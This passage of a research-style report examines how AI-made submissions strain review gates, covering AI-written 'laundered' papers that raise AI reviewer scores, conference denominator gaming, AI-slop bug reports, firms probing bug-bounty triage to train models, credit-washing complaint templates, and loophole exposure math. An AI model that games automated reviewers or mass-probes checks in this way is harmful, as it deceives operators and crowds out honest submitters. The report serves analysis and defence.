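No human reviewed the fabricated papers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected more of them. Human judgement entered only through the conference decisions used to set the thresholds. The model that wrote the papers and the three that reviewed them also came from the same company, which may have made the reviewers more receptive. But GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them, and a submitter who could probe the gate might do better. All four models are now old, and newer ones might write more convincing papers or review them more carefully.

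### Why extra reviewers may not help

Jiang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for using several reviewers. If a paper's long-run average score is a distance γ from the threshold, the chance that M reviewers reach the wrong decision is at most

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

Here σ² is the variance of a single review, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible scores. The limit shrinks quickly as M grows. But the argument depends on the reviewers' random errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers reduce the variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would, and a hundred reduce it less than two independent ones would.

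A more serious problem is that this formula counts a decision as "wrong" when it differs from the one the reviewers would reach on average over many reviews, whether or not it is right about the paper. If all the reviewers tend to overrate a certain kind of unsound paper enough to put its average score above the threshold, adding reviewers will make the wrongful approval more certain. A larger panel of similar reviewers could even help a submitter with an exploit.

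### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues tested whether one method would work on several models. They had a language model rewrite each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using an AI review of the original as a guide. The model ran no new experiments, and nobody edited the result. The researchers call this paper laundering. They tried 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two plus Claude Sonnet 4.5).

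On average, laundering raised the score by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, a statistically significant increase in nearly every combination. It cost about $0.25 per paper. Laundering tended to raise the GPT reviewers' scores more than Claude's, perhaps because language models often favour text from their own family. But Claude's scores also rose more often than they fell, so the method transferred between different companies' models.

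The increase of 0.45 points is modest. On the reviewers' scale, a 4 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 marginally above it, so laundering covered less than a quarter of that distance and would change the outcome only for papers that were already close. Baumann and colleagues measured scores, not decisions, so the experiment does not give a rate of wrongful approvals. But at $0.25 per paper, even a small effect could be worthwhile. If laundering got one paper in 50 over the threshold, each extra acceptance would cost $12.50.

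Gaming is the more likely explanation for the rewritten papers' higher scores, although clearer writing could account for some of the increase. To check whether the papers had become clearer, Baumann and colleagues looked at which words had changed. The rewriting model had mostly added hedging words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some edits were more substantial, but most of these added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

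Laundering also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues used software that represents a text's meaning and style as a list of numbers to compare the abstracts and introductions of different papers. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 means the software cannot tell two texts apart. They report 6,903 pairs of papers, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, so the statistical strength of this comparison is unclear.

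The extra similarity might help an operator detect laundering, because many papers that share a style could stand out as a group, especially if one submitter sent them all. A single laundered paper would be much harder to identify, because the shift is small and papers on the same subject resemble each other anyway. An agent could also vary its style on purpose. Honest authors who use AI to polish their English would probably end up with a similar style, so similarity alone would be weak evidence of an exploit.

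These experiments matter most for reviews written entirely by AI. People still generally make the final decision at conferences, but AI reviews already influence it. Using labels from a commercial detector, Baumann and colleagues count 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. A laundered paper would gain about 0.11 points on its average score if one of its four reviews were AI-generated, and the full 0.45 if all four were.

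### Denominator gaming

Sometimes the volume of submissions can be the exploit. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which someone floods a conference with junk papers to give a few other papers a better chance, without wanting the junk to be accepted.

The scheme depends on the conference accepting a fixed share of submissions. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 real papers and accepts 25%, or 2,500. Someone then adds 5,000 junk papers. If the conference still accepts 25% of the total, it has 3,750 places to fill. If reviewers reject all the junk, every place goes to a real paper, and the acceptance rate for real papers rises to 37.5%. In general,

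new rate for real papers = α(1 + junk papers / real papers)

where α is the fixed acceptance rate. The same arithmetic applies to any gate that approves a fixed share of submissions, such as an employer who always interviews the top 5% of applicants. It does not apply to an insurer that pays every claim it considers valid.

Shan and colleagues hypothesize in a position paper that a flood of junk submissions could change a conference's decisions, but they do not report that anyone has done this. They tested whether an agent could write a paper and submit it to a conference system without help, using a single submission that they promptly withdrew. The test shows that submission can be automated, but not that a flood of junk would change decisions.

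The main evidence offered that conferences accept a fixed share of submissions is that acceptance rates have stayed stable as submissions have grown. NeurIPS received about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and over 30,000 in 2025. From 2021 to 2025, its acceptance rate averaged 25.5%, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. Rates at other conferences varied more. At AAAI, a large general AI conference, the standard deviation was 3.2 points.

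A stable acceptance rate does not prove that the organisers are aiming for one. A conference with a fixed standard would also accept a steady share if the typical quality of submissions stayed the same as numbers grew. If many junk papers suddenly arrived, organisers with a target rate would accept more real papers to maintain it, whereas organisers with a fixed standard would let the rate fall.

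Most of the benefit would also go to other people. Shan and colleagues cite costs of roughly $2 to $15 to write a paper with AI, plus less than a dollar to submit it. Five thousand junk papers would then cost about $17,000 to $80,000 and create 1,250 extra places. A schemer with ten papers of average quality could expect only 1.25 of these, at a cost of at least $13,000 each. If all ten papers were just below the old threshold, the schemer could get them all accepted for $1,700 to $8,000 each, but authors seldom know so precisely where their papers rank.

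Repeating the exploit would be easier for a paper mill, a business that produces fraudulent papers and sells the authorship to researchers who need publications. A mill with 500 papers of average quality at the same conference could expect about 62 extra acceptances, for as little as $270 each. However, its papers might be worse than average, and 5,500 submissions from one source would be hard to hide.

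The junk also has to be bad enough for reviewers to reject. If they accepted 5% of it, real papers would get 3,500 places instead of 3,750. If they accepted 25%, real papers would get 2,500, the same as without the junk. AI reviewers accepted more than 25% of the fabricated papers in BadScientist, so a flood of such papers would take places away from real ones. Denominator gaming therefore works best when reviewers are good at recognising junk but organisers ignore its volume.

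The most direct way to defeat the scheme is to decide how many papers to accept regardless of how many are submitted. Shan and colleagues suggest committing to a range in advance. Junk submissions would then create no extra places, though the conference might have to reject good papers in an unusually strong year. Organisers who accept a fixed share of submissions could get a similar result by counting only the papers that survive a first round of review. Submission fees would make mass submission more expensive, and limiting the number of papers per verified identity would make it harder.

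Shan and colleagues are sceptical of quickly screening papers for AI-written text before review. Organisers, rather than reviewers, would have to examine thousands of suspect papers, and they could reject honest authors who used AI only for translation or polishing. Junk papers can also do damage at a conference with a fixed number of places. If every paper receives three reviews, 5,000 junk papers require 15,000 reviews from volunteers, who then have less time for genuine papers.

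## What have AI-made submissions done to real gates?

AI has helped to flood several real gates with submissions, and it has made some documents much weaker evidence of quality. Wrongful approvals are much less well documented, partly because few operators count them.

*AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton University computer scientist Narayanan, lists 50 kinds of submission that AI has made almost free to write, from cover letters to insurance claims. Narayanan rates the sources for each kind from one to three stars and marks claims that are unverified, contested or made by an interested party. He warns, for example, that one blog's figures for the cost of AI-written sales emails can't be traced to a source and are useful only as an illustration. He thinks the clearest figure comes from a cybersecurity firm in California, where a language model cut the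 replication cost twentyfold by reducing the time needed to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

Spam filters are automated gates that emails have to pass. The catalogue gives its highest rating to a finding that AI wrote 51% of all spam by April 2025. That figure counts the spam that senders produced, and filters may have blocked nearly all of it. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and one security vendor claims that people click on AI-written ones more than four times as often as on human-written ones. Click rates would be closer to a measure of success, but Narayanan flags the claim because nobody has independently replicated the vendor's numbers.

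People still make at least part of the decision at most other gates with good public records. Those records show what submitters do when submitting becomes easy, but not how a fully automated check would have performed.

### Bug reports

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws in software. Staff or volunteers check whether each reported flaw is real, a step known as triage. Bugcrowd said its queue grew by more than 334% in three weeks, which Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* places in March 2026. The figure excludes legitimate reports that researchers produced in the traditional way, so the whole queue may have grown less. Many of the new reports followed a template and gave little evidence, and Bugcrowd thinks nobody checked them before sending them.

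Bugcrowd describes three sources of these reports. Some came from novices who let an AI tool look for flaws and did not test what it found. Others came from automated pipelines that sent slightly varied reports in bulk. The rest came from accounts that Bugcrowd linked to security firms. These firms appeared to be sending vague reports from many accounts and using the verdicts to train AI systems by reinforcement learning.

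This is probing, and Bugcrowd's triage staff were unknowingly labelling data for the firms. A model trained on these verdicts gets better at recognising real flaws if triage is accurate, but it may also learn to use any loophole in triage. Bugcrowd does not name the firms or say how many accounts were involved, and it has not published its evidence for the connection.

In response, the company now permanently bans any account that farms verdicts, and the owner can appeal only by proving that an individual person runs it. Ten invalid reports trigger an identity check. Ten in a row trigger a review, which can lead to a 30-day suspension if the reports were automated and unchecked. A firm could still collect nine invalid verdicts from each account before the identity check. At that rate, the 500-probe search in the earlier example would take 56 accounts, so the check's effectiveness depends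 largely on how hard it is to open an account.

The best figures over time come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, had run a bounty for vulnerability reports since 2019 and considered it a success. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop, his term for worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability. He ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. In March, the project resumed taking reports through the platform HackerOne, without paying for them.

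Stenberg had wondered whether the flood of reports would continue without the money. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but that slop was no longer a problem. The table converts his approximate figures into yearly totals.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15–16% |
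| Confirmed vulnerabilities per year at that rate | 5 | 32 |
| Other reports per year at that rate | 99 | 176 |

Genuine reports have increased about sixfold. The maintainers also have to read many more reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities, although more of these now identify an ordinary bug worth fixing. Stenberg believes almost every report involves AI to some degree. He expects curl to publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project.

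Dropping the reward may have put off opportunists, because it removed most of what they stood to gain from an approval. Better AI tools probably explain more of the change. Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they had seen the same trends, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. Curl's decision could not have caused the trends in those projects. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to report had little reason to answer.

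Correct reports can also overwhelm a gate. HackerOne paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open-source software. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), AI had sped up vulnerability reporting so much that recipients could not sort the reports and fix the vulnerabilities in time. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April for a more familiar reason, a "massive increase of low-quality reports", as quoted in Computing.

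Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* cites estimates from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation. He estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, that some projects now receive hundreds at once, and that a maintainer, usually a volunteer, may need two to eight hours for each. At that rate, 200 reports would take one person between 10 and 40 working weeks.

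Poor submissions flooded bug-report programs, and curl later received many more good ones. Bugcrowd, curl and Nextcloud complained about wasted time, not about paying rewards for flaws that did not exist. This is probably because maintainers can try to reproduce a reported flaw, which can expose a false report even when it is persuasive enough to get read.

### Cover letters

An employer usually can't test a cover letter this way. Two studies measured what happened to cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. The platform ranks the bids by a reputation score based on past reviews, and the employer reads them and chooses. The average job in one study attracted about 51 bids.

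On 19 April 2023, the platform introduced, without notice, a tool that lets freelancers click once to generate a proposal tailored to the job. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The platform recorded every click on the tool, so researchers did not have to rely on unreliable AI detectors.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 5 million proposals for over 100,000 jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by comparing the words in each proposal with those in the job post, using TF-IDF, a method that gives more weight to words that appear often in one text but rarely in others. Proposals that repeated the job post's distinctive terms scored higher than generic ones. Before the tool arrived, freelancers with higher scores were more likely to get a callback, meaning a private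 conversation with the employer.

Nearly two-thirds of eligible freelancers tried the AI writing tool, and it wrote 16.8% of all proposals. Using it raised a proposal's tailoring score by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written the least tailored proposals gained the most, so the gap between good and bad writers narrowed.

After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. The link with callbacks weakened within a month for both hand-written and generated proposals, presumably because employers could not tell them apart. A freelancer who still spent half an hour writing a proposal got less for the effort.

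Employers adapted by relying more on reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Employers who had recently hired for similar work discounted tailoring more than others did, perhaps because they knew what the proposals used to look like. The shift may hurt newcomers, who have no reputation yet and may have depended on a good letter to get their first job.

The tool did much less for the freelancers who had it. Cui and colleagues estimate that access raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, but warn that the estimate is not robust. Narayanan's catalogue cites a 51% gain from using the tool, a figure from an earlier version of the study. Effort still seems to help. Most freelancers sent the generated text with little or no editing, but those who edited for longer received more offers, though they may have wanted those jobs more.

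Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same platform and used a language model to score how well each proposal was customised to its job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more customised improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, a large discount when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value customisation because it took effort, and freelancers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for customisation fell sharply, and customisation no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work.

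Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, partly because employers can only compare prices and able freelancers tend to charge more. The simulation assumes proposals are worthless, whereas in the real market their correlation with callbacks fell by about half. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the months after the launch, though they call this finding preliminary.

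In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation also seems to be a poor replacement for the letter. A freelancer's visible characteristics, including reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Employers who switched to reputation scores after letters stopped being a useful signal may still have learned little about freelancers' ability.

Most of these proposals were probably honest uses of AI, not exploits. An employer who hires an unsuitable person because of a generated letter has made something like a wrongful approval, but neither study counts such cases. Freelancer.com also limits how many bids each person can send, from 6 a month on the free plan to 100 on the plan that first included the tool, so mass applying was harder there than on an open jobs site. Cui and colleagues note that LinkedIn reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year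 earlier, and many observers blame AI for much of that rise.

### Claims for money

The best evidence of exploitation would come from gates that pay out on approval, because a wrongful approval there has a definite cost. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found one clear example in Brazil, where some people have tried to obtain temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. The government responded by improving its detection of them.

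The study does not report how many certificates were false, or how many people received money because of false ones. People forged medical certificates long before AI could help, and some of these applicants might otherwise have bought a forgery or altered a real certificate, so even a count of AI-made forgeries would not show how much fraud AI had added. The relevant figure is the change in benefits wrongly paid, which depends on how many forgeries passed before and after people began using AI. If a government improves its detection over the same period, it will find more forgeries even if the true number has not changed.

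The Brazilian case is one of 84 in which government services received more requests, or more complex ones, and officials or another reputable source blamed AI. Schmitz and colleagues used language models to look for such cases in 12 countries, then checked the results themselves. About 3.7% of the 2,288 candidate services met their criteria. Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. The researchers make no claim about how much AI contributed. They have figures over time for only 25 cases, and in some of those the figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In most cases, the requests came from ordinary people acting in good faith.

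Several of the more serious cases involve claims for money. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found that people now contest a refusal more often when a lot of money is at stake, but found no evidence that they are more likely to win.

The profit formula explains why people might file more cases even if their odds of winning don't improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an appeal has a 10% chance of winning €1,000, so it is worth €100 on average. If preparing it takes €150 worth of time, most people won't file. If an AI tool reduces that to €5, filing is worthwhile, and the courts receive many appeals that people used to abandon. Nine in ten will fail, but the claimants who win get money that the court agrees they were owed. The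 increase in payments would then correct earlier wrongful rejections. Exploits and valid claims both strain the court's budget, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

In the Netherlands, objections to the official property valuations used for tax also increased. Middleman firms collected fees on some types of request until a narrow change in the law stopped this. Their kind of business predates AI, though AI can make the work cheaper. Claims management companies, for example, have long sent templated claims in bulk for things like flight delays, in return for a share of the compensation.

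Grant funders also pay on approval, usually from a fixed budget. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon's finding that applications to a dozen research funders had risen by 57% since 2022. When the budget is fixed, a better applicant loses the grant if a weak proposal wins because AI made it look strong.

Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services such as court claims and tax returns, where a successful request is worth a lot of money and the difficulty of applying used to keep most people away. The break-even volume should also have fallen furthest in these services, because approvals were always valuable and effort was the only barrier.

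### Complaints about credit reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lets anyone complain online about a bank, lender or credit reporting agency. It forwards most complaints to the company, which has to respond. The CFPB now receives far more complaints than it used to, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints received | Multiple of the previous row |
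|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 2.1 |

Chen reports a fivefold increase in complaints by September 2026 and, citing research by Schmitz, attributes it to ordinary people filing with AI assistance. The CFPB's official report shows a fourfold increase between 2023 and 2025, so Chen's figure is plausible, but the report doesn't cover 2026. The CFPB also explains the increase differently, saying that it coincides with language models and AI agents that "empower bad actors" to flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

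Neither explanation rests on a count of complaints written with AI. The agency's report does not provide one, and Schmitz and colleagues say their data cannot show what AI caused. Complaints also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*, Jim McCarthy, who designed the complaints database, attributes the jump to scams on social media, publicity about the agency's lawsuits and rules, and wider political and social issues. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) says the surge reflects people's continuing frustration with financial companies.

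The type of complaint gives a better clue. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of complaints in 2025 and for almost all of the growth. A credit report lists a person's debts and missed payments. Lenders use it to decide whether to approve a loan, so removing a bad debt can be worth thousands of dollars. "Credit washing" is an exploit in which someone gets a real debt removed by disputing it falsely, for example by claiming that an identity thief ran it up.

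Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* looked for signs of credit washing in the public data. It used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to compare the 3.8 million complaints, out of 17.1 million, that included the consumer's own account. The share of published accounts that matched another word for word rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. Nobody else appears to have checked the analysis, but the matching is simple and the data were public.

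One text appeared 93,287 times, and about a third of the copies contained the same grammatical mistake. It had circulated in TikTok videos, and sellers included it in packages costing $5 to $15. In under a year, more than 5,000 people sent the agency another account, which began by describing "the quiet humdrum of everyday life" before an identity theft. Nearly a quarter of all the published accounts came from 204 templates.

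These copies are evidence that AI did not write most of the complaints. An agent can reword a complaint with almost no effort, so its user has little reason to send an exact copy. Copying a template from TikTok already took almost no effort, and whoever wrote the template had done most of the work of finding the exploit. The buyers were opportunists repeating that exploit. AI may have written some of the templates and many of the complaints that don't match any other. The 2025 copies come to about 724,000, or only 11% of the complaints received that year, because most complaints have no published account to compare.

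The differences between states also suggest that AI is not the main cause. The CFPB received the most complaints per person from Georgia and the fewest from Vermont, and Georgia's rate was about 22 times Vermont's, based on 2020 census populations. People in Vermont can use the same AI tools, so access to AI cannot explain a gap that large. Organised credit repair could explain it, since Frank on Fraud found templates concentrated in parts of Texas, Florida and Georgia. People in some states may also have more debts to dispute.

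### Did the templates work?

According to Frank on Fraud, companies granted non-monetary relief, such as correcting or deleting a record, in 45.8% of complaints that used a template, compared with 20.6% of complaints overall. If the template rate applied to all 1.7 million exact copies, companies would have granted relief about 780,000 times. This looks like the largest set of wrongful approvals in any of these domains, but the comparison has a serious flaw.

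In 2025, companies granted non-monetary relief in 40% of credit reporting complaints, 19% of credit card complaints and 5% of bank account complaints. The templates are mostly about credit reports, so the fair comparison is with other credit reporting complaints. That comparison reduces the templates' advantage from 25 percentage points to about 6, and the advantage could disappear if complaints were also matched by year. ProPublica reports that more than half of credit reporting complaints in 2024 led to relief, which is higher than the rate for templates. The 40% figure also includes templated complaints, so it doesn't show whether templates do better or worse than hand-written complaints.

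Relief also does not mean the approval was wrongful. Credit reports contain real mistakes, and someone with a genuine complaint may copy a template because they don't know how to word it. A company may delete a disputed record because checking it would cost more than the record is worth, and then nobody finds out whether the debt was real.

The companies' own suspicions are no more reliable. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB, nearly 8% of those they had received, because they suspected the consumer of fraud. But one of the three nationwide credit reporting agencies accounted for more than 90% of these returns, and it seems unlikely that it attracted nearly all the fraud. That agency may call complaints fraudulent more freely than the others do, and doing so spares it the work of resolving them.

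Relief rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the complaints. The Consumer Federation of America found that the share of servicemembers' complaints that led to relief fell from 35.4% in November 2024 to 7.4% a year later. The federation blames the CFPB's new leadership for no longer holding companies to account. If companies are rejecting more complaints of every kind, they may be wrongly approving fewer and wrongly rejecting more.

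The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before complaining to it, and it is introducing stricter identity checks. People in the industry disagree about the effect. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, the lawyer Joann Needleman says false complaints were burying real ones. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, expects the extra hurdles to deter honest people without meaningfully reducing frivolous complaints.

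### The missing counts

To count wrongful approvals, an operator has to recheck submissions it has already approved. When wrongful approvals are rare, it has to recheck many of them to get a useful estimate. Suppose an insurer pays 100,000 claims automatically and then investigates 300 of them at random. If all 300 are genuine, the insurer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the claims were false, so almost 1,000 could still be false. An insurer that does find a problem has little reason to publish it, since the news would interest fraudsters as well as customers.

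The available cases are also unlikely to be typical. In 87% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, people had used language models to write legally sophisticated text with little effort. They point out that officials can recognise AI-written prose, whereas a form that an agent has filled in with a date and an amount may look identical to one filled in by a person. Automated gates rely heavily on such forms. The expense claims and small insurance claims that an agent could exploit most easily are therefore among the least likely to appear in a public record of AI-made submissions.

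Even when an operator finds false submissions, it usually doesn't know whether AI produced them. Freelancer.com is an exception because it owned the writing tool and logged its use. The CFPB's complaints database was unusual because outsiders could read the submissions and search them for copies. According to Frank on Fraud, the CFPB has said it will stop publishing consumers' accounts because they give only one side of the story.

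## How long do loopholes stay open, and how much gets through?

A loophole can exist for years without causing the operator any losses. Losses begin when someone first uses it and continue until the operator closes it. Agents can cause larger losses than people even if the operator closes the loophole sooner, because they can send so many submissions in that time.

### The life of a loophole

Computer security researchers have studied the same problem in software. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, describe seven states that a software flaw can go through: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Correction means the developer has released a fix, usually called a patch. Scripting means someone has turned the exploit into a program or recipe that people with little skill can use. Death means hardly any vulnerable systems remain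 or attackers have lost interest. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* adds a stage of private exploitation before disclosure, when only the discoverer and a few associates use the flaw.

Five stages are enough for a gate:

1. Discovery: someone works out that the loophole exists.
2. First use: a submitter sends something through it, and the exposure window opens.
3. Notice: the operator realises that a pattern of approvals is wrong.
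4. Repair: the operator changes the check, and the exposure window closes.
5. Review: the operator rechecks past approvals and recovers what it can.

In the expense example, an accountant might notice two identical amounts months after the first duplicate claim. The company would then fix the check that missed the duplicate and search old claims for others.

Arbaugh and colleagues traced three flaws through break-ins reported to the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University. One flaw was in phf, a program for searching a directory through a website. Its discoverer published it in February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. Few break-ins occurred until someone released a script to exploit it in June. Break-ins rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998. Those through a flaw in BIND, which translates between internet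 names and addresses, lasted only about six months, probably because administrators maintained such an important program more carefully. In all three cases, a fix had been available for at least a month before victims reported break-ins.

Arbaugh and colleagues conclude that automating an exploit, more than disclosing it, leads to widespread break-ins. Their data came only from sites that chose to report, and people report old flaws less often as they lose interest, so break-ins may have declined more slowly than the data suggest. But the conclusion fits the profit formula, because a script lowers the replication cost for everyone who obtains a copy. A script for the phf flaw appeared four months after the flaw was disclosed, while an agent that finds an exploit can start repeating it the same day.

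### Counting submissions as well as days

Suppose the operator notices an exploit after M submissions have used it. Submissions arrive at a rate of r a day, and the repair takes T days from the moment of notice. If each submission has a chance p of approval, then on average

exposure window = M/r + T

wrongful approvals = p(M + rT)

With p = 0.5, M = 200 and T = 5, fraudsters who work by hand and send 10 false claims a day reach 200 claims after 20 days. The loophole closes on day 25, after the insurer has wrongly approved 125 claims. Agents that send 2,000 a day reach 200 claims in 2.4 hours. The loophole closes after 5.1 days, but by then the insurer has wrongly approved 5,100 claims.

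The agents had about a fifth as much time but got 41 times as many claims through. Submissions made while the loophole was open rose from 250 to 10,200. An insurer that recorded only how many days its loopholes stayed open would think it was doing better, so it also needs to count the submissions that arrive during that time.

The arrival rate also determines which delay lets through more wrongful approvals. At 10 claims a day, halving M prevents 50 wrongful approvals, while halving T prevents about 12. At 2,000 a day, halving M still prevents 50, but halving T prevents 2,500. The two delays contribute equally when r = M/T, which is 40 claims a day in this example. Above that rate, quicker repairs prevent more wrongful approvals than quicker notice does.

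An attack can take much longer to contain than to detect. In September 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure and worked there independently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026), detection took 19 minutes, but the response began 19 hours later and containment took another nine hours, so almost 99% of the total time came after detection.

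Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec, quoted in the article, advises companies to measure how quickly they can limit an attack rather than how quickly they can patch. An insurer could limit an attack by sending every claim to human reviewers until the software is repaired. If it did so within an hour of noticing the exploit, the agents would get about 140 claims through instead of 5,100, but honest claimants would wait longer for their money.

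### When notice comes from an audit

The formula assumes that operators notice an exploit once enough suspicious claims accumulate. Some operators, however, discover an exploit only at their next scheduled audit. In that case, M is the number of submissions that arrive before the audit.

Suppose the insurer audits its claims every 90 days and the audit always finds the exploit. If the exploit starts at a random time, it runs for an average of 45 days before the audit, and the repair takes another five.

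| False claims a day | What alerts the insurer | Days open | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The 200th claim | 25 | 125 |
| 2,000 | The 200th claim | 5.1 | 5,100 |
| 10 | A quarterly audit | 50 | 250 |
| 2,000 | A quarterly audit | 50 | 50,000 |

If the insurer audits quarterly, sending claims 200 times as fast produces 200 times as many wrongful approvals, because the extra claims don't make the insurer notice any sooner. Agents that started just after an audit would get about 95,000 claims through. But an audit can catch slow exploits sooner. A fraudster who sends one claim a day would need 200 days to reach the 200th claim, and the insurer would have carried out at least two audits by then.

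M could also be much larger than 200 if agents vary their claims or spread them among many insurers, which makes the pattern harder to see.

The delay before notice can be long even when people are looking for intruders. Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, measures dwell time, the time an intruder is present before the victim finds out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cases of espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. The IT worker cases are unusually similar to wrongful approvals at a gate because the workers had passed an employer's checks.

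A long delay also makes the review harder. Some intruders Mandiant investigated had been present for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep activity logs for only 90. An insurer that kept logs for 90 days and noticed an exploit after 400 could recheck less than a quarter of the period.

### Are attackers getting faster?

If agents speed up the discovery of flaws but people repair them no faster, attackers should exploit more flaws soon after disclosure, and more systems should still be vulnerable at that point. Software security is one of the few fields with regular measurements of both.

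Most publicly disclosed software flaws receive an entry, called a CVE record, in a shared catalogue. VulnCheck, a company that provides information about exploits, compares the date of each record with the earliest evidence of an attack. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median time from record to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%. About 200 flaws reached the list of exploited flaws within 31 days, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of new CVE records had grown by 45% in six months.

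That growth may explain part of the fall in the median. When a larger share of known flaws is new, a larger share of exploited flaws will be new, even if attackers work no faster. Attackers also still use old flaws. About 30% of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in those six months had been public for over a year.

VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. So far, AI has increased the supply of known flaws much more than the number that attackers use. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure, so the 2026 figures will rise. However, Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

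Google's own series looks more dramatic. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean time to exploitation of 63 days in 2018, and Kutscher estimates −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means exploitation came before the patch, but a few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time can pull the mean below zero. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it, the mean is about −7 days. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year AI became the direct cause of breaches, and writes that most successful intrusions still result from basic human and organisational failures.

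Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how quickly attackers exploit flaws after disclosure. Its average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the blog post *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter* (2026), someone who works on the competing database VulnDB argues that the trend mostly reflects skewed data. Hardly anyone tracked exploitation in 2018, when the site's chart begins. The site also takes its disclosure dates from a US government database, which may list a flaw long after people have started discussing it. If researchers publish a flaw in January, attackers exploit it in February and the database lists it in March, the site counts it as exploited before disclosure. The site counts 320 such flaws for 2024, while VulnDB counts 89.

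These sources agree that attackers can act on some flaws very quickly after learning about them, but they do not show that attackers exploit most flaws within a day.

### Are repairs getting slower?

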